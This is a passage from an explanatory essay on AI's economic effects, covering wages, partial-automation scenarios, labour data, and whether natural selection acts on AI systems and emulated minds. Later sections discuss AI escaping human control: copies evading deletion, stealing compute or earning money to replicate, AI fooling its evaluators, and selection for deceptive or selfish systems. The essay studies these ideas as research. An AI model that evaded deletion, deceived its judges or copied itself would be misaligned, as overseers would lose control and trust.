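|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5.66 | $183 |
| 100 | $4.00 | $200 |
| 200 | $2.83 | $166 |
| 300 | $2.31 | $93 |
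| 400 | $2.00 | No scarcity left, so no extra pay |

Better checking tools at first make each person more valuable, but they eventually make checkers plentiful. Once each person can supervise 400 copies, 100 people can supervise every copy worth running. If the copies can also check each other, people lose this advantage. Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to verify AI, because systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors. That is a good reason for caution, but a firm may still use AI checkers if they are cheap and usually work.

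Catalini and colleagues describe several other ways this support for wages could fail. Companies can profit from using AI without checking it, as long as someone else bears most of the cost of its mistakes. Experts who record their judgements create the data that trains their replacements. If AI does the routine work that junior staff used to learn from, fewer people become skilled enough to check it. The shrinking supply might raise the remaining experts' pay for a while, but it would not help people who never got a first job. Laws that hold firms liable for damage would increase demand for checking, though firms could buy insurance instead of employing human reviewers if that cost less.

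### Faster innovation

Restrepo also extends the model to let AI do scientific research, so that technology improves as compute grows. The rate of improvement is the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, technology improves by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. Since technology now multiplies what each person adds, wages also rise by 10 per cent a year, even as the labour share goes to zero.

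We can add Barnett's fixed factor to this. If c is the share of income that goes to land, then in the long run

wage growth = growth of compute × (1/β − c)

With β at 2 and c at 0.1, wages grow by 8 per cent a year instead of 10. They fall only if β is above 10, meaning new ideas very quickly become hard to find. With β at 20, they would shrink by 1 per cent a year. Land alone therefore isn't enough to bring wages down while research is still productive.

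The formula stops applying once technology reaches its physical limits, which are the basis for the long-run pessimism in Epoch AI's article. The critic who replied to Barnett finds it absurd to worry about wages at that point, because a civilization that had reached the limits of physics would have colonized the galaxy and could meet everyone's needs without effort. It probably could, but a person who owned nothing and had only their labor to sell would still depend on other people's willingness to share.

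## What do near-term forecasts and current labour data show?

Models of full automation describe pay once AI can do every job. For now, AI does part of the work in many office jobs and very little physical work. Forecasts for the next few years therefore need to cover an economy where some people compete with AI, others benefit from it, and many have to change jobs.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy in this condition up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September.

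### A model of partial automation

The model has two groups of workers. Cognitive workers, who make up 62 per cent of the total, have jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. Everyone else works in fields such as construction, cleaning and transport. AI affects only cognitive work, case by case. For example, a law firm might use it to review some contracts but not others.

Suppose AI takes over a whole review that used to take $100 of a lawyer's time. If AI more than doubles productivity, the review now costs about $45. The lawyer loses $100, the owners of the hardware and software receive $45, and the client has $55 left to spend on other things, including work that only people do. If AI raises productivity by only 35 per cent, the review costs $74 and the client saves just $26, but the lawyer still loses $100. Automation that saves little money can therefore be worse for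 workers as a whole than automation that saves a lot.

Cognitive workers who lose their jobs can look for work in either group. In normal times, searching in the other group is about a sixth as effective as searching in their own, because a software engineer, for example, needs time to retrain as an electrician. The two more disruptive scenarios assume that switching is even harder.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI was involved in about 1.4 per cent of the work that people do. They differ in how fast that share grows and in how AI is used:

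| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Total output (GDP), compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
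| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would be by 2030 and how widely people would use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median results were close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what the public expects, and the public has no special knowledge of where AI is going.

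### Why total pay hardly changes in the extreme scenario

If the economy would produce $100 without AI, workers would receive 60 per cent of that, or $60. In the extreme scenario, it produces $132.40 and workers receive 45.2 per cent, or $59.80. Their total income barely changes because their share falls by about a quarter while output grows by about a third.

Calculating total pay from wages and employment gives nearly the same result. The average wage rises by 9.7 per cent, but overall unemployment goes from 3.8 to 11.9 per cent, so 8.4 per cent fewer people have jobs. Multiplying 1.097 by 0.916 gives 1.005, so total pay is half a per cent higher than it would have been.

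| Who receives the income | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | $37.40 | $25.80 |
| Other workers | $22.60 | $34.00 |
| Owners of capital | $40.00 | $72.60 |
| Total | $100.00 | $132.40 |

Owners of capital receive the whole gain in output, and about $11 moves from cognitive workers to everyone else. Wages outside cognitive jobs rise because cheap office work doesn't make up for a shortage of builders or nursing assistants. At the model's growth rates, a cognitive worker who earned $40 an hour in mid-2026 would earn about $37.50 in 2030, compared with $42.40 without AI. Someone in another job who started at $40 would earn about $57.

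In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) welcomes this result and points out that total pay can hold steady if output grows enough to make up for labour's smaller share. That is correct, but the near-perfect balance in the extreme scenario depends on an uncertain assumption about how much more capital investors supply when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues assume that when capital earns 1 per cent more, its quantity grows by 3 per cent. Their results imply that total pay ends up about 17 per cent lower than without AI if the quantity grows by only 1 per cent, and about 17 per cent higher if investors can supply any amount at the old return.

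In Noah Smith's example, a shortage of compute protected the doctor's job. Here a shortage of capital hurts workers, because each scenario fixes in advance how much work AI takes over. A shortage doesn't return that work to people, and it makes equipment more expensive for everyone. Real firms would probably automate less if chips were expensive, so the model may exaggerate the damage from a shortage.

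The model is of little use for predicting the effects of full substitution, because it assumes that AI remains unable to do 38 per cent of human work. If robots could do that work too, the people whose wages rise by a third in the model would also be competing with machines. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics. Average wages could rise until 2030 and collapse later, as in Korinek and Suh's earlier model.

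The model also treats managers and clerks as one group with one wage. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect management jobs to grow over the next decade while office support and retail jobs decline. They estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation, and that more than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs. If they are right, the average for cognitive workers hides large losses among people who were already not well paid.

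### Skill and coordination

The skill of a single AI agent may be a poor guide to when the economy will change, because most production takes place in organizations. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that agents' ability to work together has its own threshold, separate from skill. Their formal paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), illustrates this with an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators.

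A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer the reverse. Firms need both skills and the weaker one limits them, so a coder working alone scores only 1.8 overall. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and scores 5 overall. An AI can therefore outperform the average person and still do worse than a team of people with different strengths. More copies of the same AI don't help, because they all have the same weaknesses.

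Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings cost more than another worker adds. In the example,

best size of firm = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is six people. At 0.9 the best size is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because each additional worker raises the others' output enough to increase output per head. If AI agents scored above 1, one giant AI firm could take over any market large enough to absorb its output. Greater skill makes a firm more productive but doesn't change its best size.

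Today's agents seem to be well short of this. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, partly because they lost information when handing work to each other. Those tests used older models, but in September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and most of the rest to single agents working for longer.

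Pay can fall a long way before AI reaches the coordination threshold. The example measures pay in units of what it costs to run one copy:

| | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI is better than everyone at coding and writing | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, all 14 people still have jobs, but they earn less for the same work because firms staffed by AI have entered the market and pushed the price of output down to their own costs. In the third row, people earn less than half of what a copy costs to run, because each copy produces far more than a person does. The running cost of a copy is therefore a floor for human pay only while people are at least as productive as copies.

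### Does pay fall before employment?

Imas concludes that AI's effects will probably show up in wages before employment or market structure. In the example, people keep working because they would otherwise have only 0.25 to live on. When Imas and colleagues raise that figure to 1, people are less willing to accept pay cuts and jobs disappear much sooner. All 12 coders and writers stay employed as AI coordination improves from 0.80 to about 0.85, when AI firms undercut the human ones and all 12 lose their jobs at once. That level is well below the coordination threshold of 1, so AI wouldn't need extraordinary coordination to cause sudden job losses.

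The example also assumes that wages adjust immediately. Korinek and colleagues assume that they adjust slowly, and that employers lay people off in the meantime. They ran their extreme scenario at several speeds:

| Time for cognitive pay to close half the gap to its new level | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 year (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
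| 2.4 years | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| About 7 years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

AI is equally capable in every row. If pay adjusts at once, the damage appears in wages in both the Anthropic and DeepMind models. If pay adjusts slowly, wages look healthy while a quarter of cognitive workers are out of a job. The 11.5 per cent figure alone is therefore a poor summary of how badly these workers fare.

Studies that Korinek and colleagues cite support each assumption for a different group of workers. Employers rarely cut the pay of staff who keep their jobs, but the pay of new hires closely follows productivity. Early effects of AI should therefore be easiest to find among people who are starting a job or looking for one.

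### Jobs and pay so far

Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI as mixed, and they consider the overall effects on the labour market muted so far. These findings give little support to the prediction that wages will change first, but they don't rule it out, because AI is still involved in only a small share of work.

Hiring shows clearer signs of trouble. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The institute attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and suggests AI as a possible cause.

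The country has roughly 100 million knowledge workers, so a gap of 1.5 million is about 1.5 per cent of them. If AI had caused all of it, the loss would already be larger than the 0.5 per cent fall in cognitive employment predicted for 2030 in the modest scenario, though less than half the 3.9 per cent fall in the substantial scenario. But AI is unlikely to have caused all of it. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do few jobs reliably, and employers also faced higher interest rates after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on whether the old trend would have continued.

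AI's effects on employment should appear first among new graduates. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data suggesting that AI has made the job market as tough for some of them as a major recession would, especially in computer science. This fits the idea that firms protect existing staff and hire fewer beginners. We would also expect it if AI took over junior tasks and then went no further, so it can't show whether experienced workers will be affected next.

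Unemployment could stay low even if AI were replacing a lot of cognitive work. Tabarrok points out that as accountants retire, young people can choose nursing instead of accounting, so the number of accountants falls without anyone losing a job or having to retrain. He therefore thinks the Anthropic model is too pessimistic about adjustment, though he concedes that this process won't have much effect by 2030. Such gradual adjustment helps people who haven't yet chosen a career more than those who have just finished a computer science degree.

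Official statistics may also miss some of the job gains. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labour data can fail to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies. New kinds of job may not have a category yet, which can make them harder to count than losses in existing occupations.

Even complete and accurate data for 2026 couldn't show which of the three scenarios is under way, because they share the same starting point and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Small effects today are consistent with both a modest change and the early part of an extreme one.

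### How much of a worker AI can replace

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults and reported in August 2026 that one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. This is direct evidence that AI is replacing people on some tasks, but not that it is replacing whole jobs. The survey counts someone who stops sending a translator one document a month the same as someone who no longer needs an assistant. It also doesn't show whether the coworkers and contractors lost income or moved on to other work.

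Epoch AI's November test of six models comes closer to testing the assumption behind subsistence wages. Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, fell short of its standard for an employee. Firms can still cut jobs without a model that meets this standard, by giving AI the tasks it does well and dividing the rest among fewer people. But those people would then complement AI, like the supervisors in the first worked example, and their pay could rise.

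Prices also suggest that AI copies cannot yet fully replace office workers. By the earlier estimate, an hour of work from a strong model cost about $7.60 in May 2026, far less than most American office workers earn. If copies could fully replace those workers, employers would have a strong reason to switch, and office wages should be falling quickly. Slow adoption and a shortage of chips could partly explain why they are not, but the simplest explanation is that an hour of a copy's work is not yet equivalent to an hour of a person's. A model that met Epoch's standard at that price would be much stronger evidence for the subsistence argument, at least for jobs like those at Epoch.

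## Does natural selection act on AI systems?

In the first worked example, a variant that cost $1 an hour to run replaced one that cost $2, although nobody set out to remove the older one. Whether a change like this counts as natural selection depends on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. Members of the population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some kinds must leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software as well as animals.

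### What counts as reproduction for an AI

| Condition | In animals | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Members of a species differ in size, speed and behaviour | Variants differ in their weights, instructions or tools |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive their parents' genes | A fine-tuned model (one that somebody has trained further) behaves much like the model it came from, and rewritten instructions keep much of the old text |
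| Differences in reproduction | Some animals leave more offspring | Operators run more copies of some variants, which gain deployment share (their share of all running copies) |

Starting another copy of a model reproduces the variant exactly, so copying alone creates no new variants.

Inheritance is looser when a company trains a new model from scratch, because the new model keeps none of the old weights. But developers usually reuse designs, data and training methods, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that any resemblance between one generation and the next is enough to count as inheritance. Web browsers also evolve by this standard, since Google's Chrome spread, rivals imitated it, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer fell out of use. The conditions for natural selection are so easy to meet that we can infer little from them about how strong selection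 is or where it leads.

### How quickly a small advantage spreads

The replicator equation describes how a variant's share of the population changes from one round to the next:

new share = old share × (the variant's copying rate ÷ the average copying rate)

For AI, a round occurs each time operators reallocate their compute. Only relative rates affect each variant's share, so if operators triple the number of copies of every variant, the shares stay the same.

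Suppose a variant has 1 per cent of all copies and grows 5 per cent faster each round than the rest. The ratio of its copies to all others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. The variant reaches half the population after n rounds, when 1.05^n = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94.

| Rounds | Share of all copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 47 | 9% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 141 | 91% |
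| 188 | 99% |

If operators reallocate compute daily, 94 rounds take three months. If they do so weekly, the same change takes nearly two years, and a variant that its developer withdraws after one year reaches only 11 per cent. A variant with a 50 per cent advantage needs just over 11 rounds to reach half. Small advantages therefore matter only if a variant stays in use for many rounds, or if its successors inherit whatever made it popular.

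### Separating selection from redesign

While operators choose among variants, developers keep changing them. If the average running cost falls, operators may have switched to cheaper variants, or developers may have made all of them cheaper. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates the two. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

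change in the average = Cov(f ÷ average f, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is the trait, such as running cost, f is a variant's copying rate, and z′ is the trait's value in the variant's offspring. The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with above-average copying, so it captures selection. The other term measures the change in the trait from parent to offspring, averaged over the population after selection.

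Suppose two variants each make up half the copies, and the first costs 2 dollars an hour to run while the second costs 1 dollar. Operators copy the first at a rate of 0.8 and the second at a rate of 1.2, and then developers make both 20 per cent cheaper to run.

| | Dearer variant | Cheaper variant | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% of copies at $2.00 | 50% of copies at $1.00 | $1.50 |
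| After operators reallocate | 40% at $2.00 | 60% at $1.00 | $1.40 |
| After developers redesign | 40% at $1.60 | 60% at $0.80 | $1.12 |

Selection lowered the average by 10 cents and redesign lowered it by 28, so selection accounts for about a quarter of the fall. The two can also work against each other, for instance when many customers choose a variant for a habit its developer is trying to train away.

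Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured both effects in a population they built to meet Lewontin's conditions. In each run, 20 agents did long multiplications for 25 rounds. All of them used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but every token of output cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they were doing.

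Where mistakes were expensive, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Where tokens were expensive, answers shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. An agent that writes 309 tokens per answer goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that writes 160 lasts until the seventeenth.

These changes could have come partly from the rewriting, since the model that rewrote the instructions might tend to make them more careful. So Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though with only ten runs the rise could be chance. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from 67 per cent, and Pilgrim and colleagues attribute those differences to selection. They also attribute the drop in tokens to selection,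 but not the extra tokens that agents wrote in the market that punished mistakes. The comparison probably overstates the effect of rewriting in that market, because fewer than one agent a round went bankrupt and so there were fewer rewrites.

### Hendrycks's argument

The experiment shows that selection can change a population of AI agents when someone sets up the whole cycle of success, copying and variation. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, expects competition to create the same cycle in the real economy.

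Hendrycks thinks there will be many AI systems rather than one, because an army, a company and a private user want different things. Developers will base new systems on successful old ones, and less successful companies will imitate the leaders. At first people will check what their AI systems do. After months without a serious mistake, firms will drop the checks to save money, then hand over vaguer tasks along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. Eventually AI systems will design their own successors, and what the original developers intended will matter less and less. Since a new generation of software can take minutes, all this could go far within one human lifetime. Hendrycks grants that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent it. (Hendrycks also argues that selection would favour selfish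 AI systems, which is a further claim about traits.)

Most of this describes people giving up control over decisions, not over copying. A firm that lets an AI run its advertising can still cancel the subscription and buy a different one. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on a later step, in which AI systems choose or build the next generation. Pressure to cut costs leads less directly to that step than to fewer checks.

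### Is it more like breeding livestock?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that these conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the textbook case, offspring inherit from one or two parents, differences between generations are small, and nobody plans the changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea of what a change will do.

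Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference for predicting what AI systems will be like is who controls reproduction. Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if its kind has escaped that control. People decided to build GPT-5, just as they decide which AI systems to approve, release or drop. It didn't come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Both wild and domesticated animals fit Lewontin's minimal definition of natural selection, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks starts from that definition and then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection in the wild.

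This criticism of the argument's form is fair, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, as they partly acknowledge. An army might breed AI systems to be lethal, and these would still count as domesticated. Charles Darwin also described unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to by favouring certain animals. Something similar happened in the experiment where tokens were expensive. Its designers controlled all the copying, yet the payment rule produced agents that gave wrong answers nine times out of ten, which no one paying for arithmetic would want.

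### Putting people into the model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for offering only verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models. He wanted a model that assumes people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. It would also assume that people can use contracts to tie an AI's reward to its results, as employers do with human workers, and can stop investing in systems that shirk.

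Harris's model, published three years after Hendrycks's paper, makes an assumption about copying close to Cowen's. Each AI proposes successors, and people control how much compute each successor gets, which sets its copying rate, but not what the successors are like. Since one round of redesign can change almost everything, Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

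In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a result which implies that the average copying rate could never fall if nobody redesigned anything. Harris finds no such guarantee once AI systems redesign themselves. A lineage's long-run success then depends on how good its members are at designing successful successors, as well as on how popular they are now. Suppose one AI grows by 50 per cent in the first round but designs successors that hold steady, while another holds steady in the first round but designs successors that grow by 10 per cent a round. The second AI's descendants outnumber the first's from the sixth generation of successors onwards.

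Harris then assumes that copying rates have an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself. Under these conditions, the population concentrates on the designs with the highest copying rate that any lineage can reach. So AI systems end up pleasing people, as Cowen expected, but only by the measure people use to allocate compute, and an AI can also score well on that measure by fooling its judges. Harris suggests allocating compute based on objective tests instead of human impressions.

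The model has no contracts, so it doesn't test Cowen's other assumption. Its AI systems also can't communicate or change how they design successors in response to what people do. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes than for estimating how likely Hendrycks's prediction is to come true.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, on what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

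Programmers have bred software for decades by generating variants, testing them and keeping the best, and developers now improve the instructions for language models in the same way. Ecosystems of programs that copy themselves and compete have so far existed mainly in closed experiments. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no goal for them, and some soon evolved to exploit neighbouring programs rather than do the work of copying.

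The distinction closely matches Boudry and Friederich's line between domesticated and feral, so both sides mostly agree on the principle and disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is. The *PNAS* paper argues that some AI research is edging towards it. Its example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the developers chose the tests, which are standard sets of programming problems, so people still decide what counts as success. By the *PNAS* paper's definition, that makes it a breeder scenario, although the developers are breeding for skill at rewriting software, including the agents' own code.

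### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

In most living things, genes change at random and don't carry what the parent learned. AI systems have neither limit, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. What a model learns on the job can go into its successors' weights or stored notes, and the model can also improve a successor by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find existing code that provides them and add it. Bacteria can also pick up useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, from unrelated species, but they can't search for the ones they need.

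Foresight greatly reduces the number of failed attempts. Suppose one random change in 10,000 is an improvement, while one in 20 of a model's own ideas is. The model needs about 20 attempts for each improvement instead of 10,000. If the useful code already exists somewhere, the model may not have to invent anything.

Boudry and Friederich treat the same features as reasons to call AI evolution less Darwinian, because large jumps and borrowing between lineages reduce the role of selection. The two views are compatible because foresight and borrowed code belong to the redesign term in the Price equation. An AI population could therefore change much faster than any animal species while selection explained only a small part of the change. Selection would still affect which redesigned variants lasted.

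### Who decides what gets copied now

People still control nearly all of the selection among AI systems. Developers choose which models to train and release, and customers choose which to pay for. Software often starts and stops copies as demand changes, and an agent may start helpers for part of a job, but both work under rules people set and on hardware people pay for. The Brighter Side of News reports that systems that improve themselves mostly remain in closed test environments. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They consider this copying an opening to the ecosystem scenario but not yet a product of evolution.

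Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when an AI deployment has become an evolving lineage. They would check it for five properties:

- it can start new copies by itself
- its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next
- something alters them, such as fine-tuning or self-editing
- rewards, sales or survival favour some versions over others
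- it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers

Many current agents have some version of several of these, but people are generally still needed to connect them, so a copy's success leads to more copies like it only if someone decides to make them.

Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a deployed model has nothing at stake because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That seems right for a single session but too strong for a model variant. If customers prefer a model for some habit, its share of deployments grows, and its developer has a reason to keep the habit in the next version. Selection changed the population of agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment even though the agents didn't know that anything was at stake.

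### What could turn breeding into an ecosystem

Open-weight models make central control harder, because anyone can change them and share the result. The *PNAS* paper compares this to ecology more than to farming. Boudry answers that it is still breeding even when many people do it, since medieval farmers also developed their crops without a central plan. The different aims of AI breeders might even prevent one type of AI from taking over. This is a good reply for copies that somebody chose, but it doesn't cover copies that keep running after everyone has lost track of them.

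Breeding for intelligence might also weaken the breeders' control. Selecting cows for milk didn't help them escape, but AI developers select for the kind of ability that lets people control animals. Boudry counters that chess computers far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to switch off. But a chess program can only choose moves, so we can learn little from it about agents that write software and operate other computers. Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, and could miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either, but a badly bred dog can do only limited damage.

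The three also warn that any control short of perfect selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose stray copies are spreading, and each round defenders delete 90 per cent of the ordinary ones but only half of those belonging to an evasive variant. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies then grows fivefold every round, and the evasive variant goes from one copy in a million to more than half the population in nine rounds. But if each copy makes fewer than one extra copy per round, even the evasive variant shrinks in number while its share grows, and the whole population dies out. Control therefore doesn't have to catch every copy, as long as it makes every variant shrink. Boudry, who thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

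Stray copies would also need hardware, so they would have to steal computing time or earn the money to pay for it. In the worked example, an hour of a copy's work sold for 4 dollars and cost 2 dollars to run, and the operator kept the difference. A copy that controlled its own earnings could spend that difference on running a second copy, and the two could then pay for four. The more profit the copies made, the faster they could multiply, without a person approving each one. The growth would stop once the price of work fell to the running cost.

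## Which traits would competition among copies favour?

Which traits spread depends on who chooses the minds to copy and what they can observe when choosing. Hanson and Caplan both imagined populations of ems, but they expected different people to make that choice. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), considered competition between whole families of copies. Nick Bostrom asked what competition would leave of a mind if nobody were in charge, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Hendrycks wrote about AI systems in general, including those that companies train today.

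| | Who or what decides which minds multiply | Traits that spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Ems, by agreeing to copying, and the investors who lend to them | Valuing life even when it is hard or short, working long hours |
| Caplan | Buyers and owners | Docility and little personal life |
| Shulman | Competition between families of copies | Accepting deletion for the good of the family |
| Bostrom | Competition that nobody controls | Efficiency, at the expense of leisure, play and perhaps consciousness |
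| Hendrycks | Firms and governments under pressure, and later AI systems | Selfishness and deception |

### Why a few willing people are enough

Most people would refuse to be copied for a life of constant work at subsistence pay. Hanson's prediction allows for this, because the very few who would agree can be copied cheaply until their attitude is common.

Among humans, values spread slowly even when they lead to large families. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. Suppose one person in a million belongs to such a group, all its children stay, and everyone else has two children per family. The group grows 4.5-fold each generation and reaches half the population after about nine generations, or well over 200 years. One willing em needs 20 doublings to outnumber a million unwilling ones, and an operator with the hardware ready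 could make all those copies in a day.

Copying preserves values exactly, so this can happen without any new trait evolving. Someone only has to find the people who already have the most extreme values. Hanson expects investors to search for them, since people who will work hard for little are the most likely to repay a loan. If scanning a brain is expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen ems might fill almost every job. After that, values could change only as fast as individual ems change with age or adapt to extreme conditions.

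The search gets much harder when employers want several rare traits at once. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the right skill, one in 10,000 would accept the pay, and one in 100 would stay sane as one of a million copies. If these traits are independent, about eight people alive today have all three. If employers also want a fourth trait that one person in 1,000 has, probably nobody alive has all four. Employers would then have to alter an em's mind or accept one that lacks some of the traits.

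Developers of trained models can try to train the attitude they want into a model or write it into its instructions, so they don't have to search for a willing person. They also don't need the model's consent to run more copies, so selection by consent hardly applies.

### Hard-working ems or docile ones?

Selection for willingness to work cheaply doesn't necessarily favour the most desperate workers. Hanson measures wages per unit of output, not per hour, so an em who produces twice as much as a rival can earn almost twice as much an hour and still be the cheaper choice.

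Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, the most successful ems would be those who earn the highest long-term return on their investments, including new copies. Ems who are too reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of wealth and population. Those who copy themselves for company would be numerous for a while, but they would spend money on copies that don't earn it back. Leisure would survive only to the extent that it raises productivity enough to make up for the lost working time. An em who takes one hour off in every ten would have to be at least 11 per cent more productive in the other nine. Raising children would rarely be worth the cost, because an employer can copy a trained adult.

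Competition would also change attitudes to death. Suppose it costs 1,000 dollars to start a copy that has a one in five chance of earning 10,000 dollars and otherwise runs out of money and loses its hardware. On average the copy earns 2,000 dollars, twice what it cost. An em who thinks of the likely outcome as death will probably decline. An em who accepts loses only what has happened since the copy was made, and Hanson compares its attitude to how people feel about forgetting a party because they drank too much. Over many such gambles, its lineage can afford far more copies than the lineage of an em who declines.

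Caplan, writing at Econlib, thinks buyers would choose the most robot-like people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He uses this to dispute Hanson's conclusion and also his method, since Hanson often infers ems' behaviour from what people usually do, and a tiny, hand-picked group needn't resemble people in general. Caplan also concludes that ems selected for docility would pose no serious threat to humanity, even in the long run.

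The two predictions overlap, because Hanson also expects lenders to prefer people with pliable values. The difference matters most in jobs that require workers to use judgement or resist pressure. A lawyer who gives way to everyone is a poor negotiator, so an employer would want one who obeys the client but stands up to the other side. For trained models, Caplan better explains who decides, but developers and customers don't always want the same thing, so a model that obeys its user may disobey its developer.

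### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman expects competition to favour families of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the family, much as worker bees do for a hive. He calls such a family a superorganism. A family loses little by deleting a copy if another copy preserves almost everything the deleted one knew, and the deletion can free a lot of hardware.

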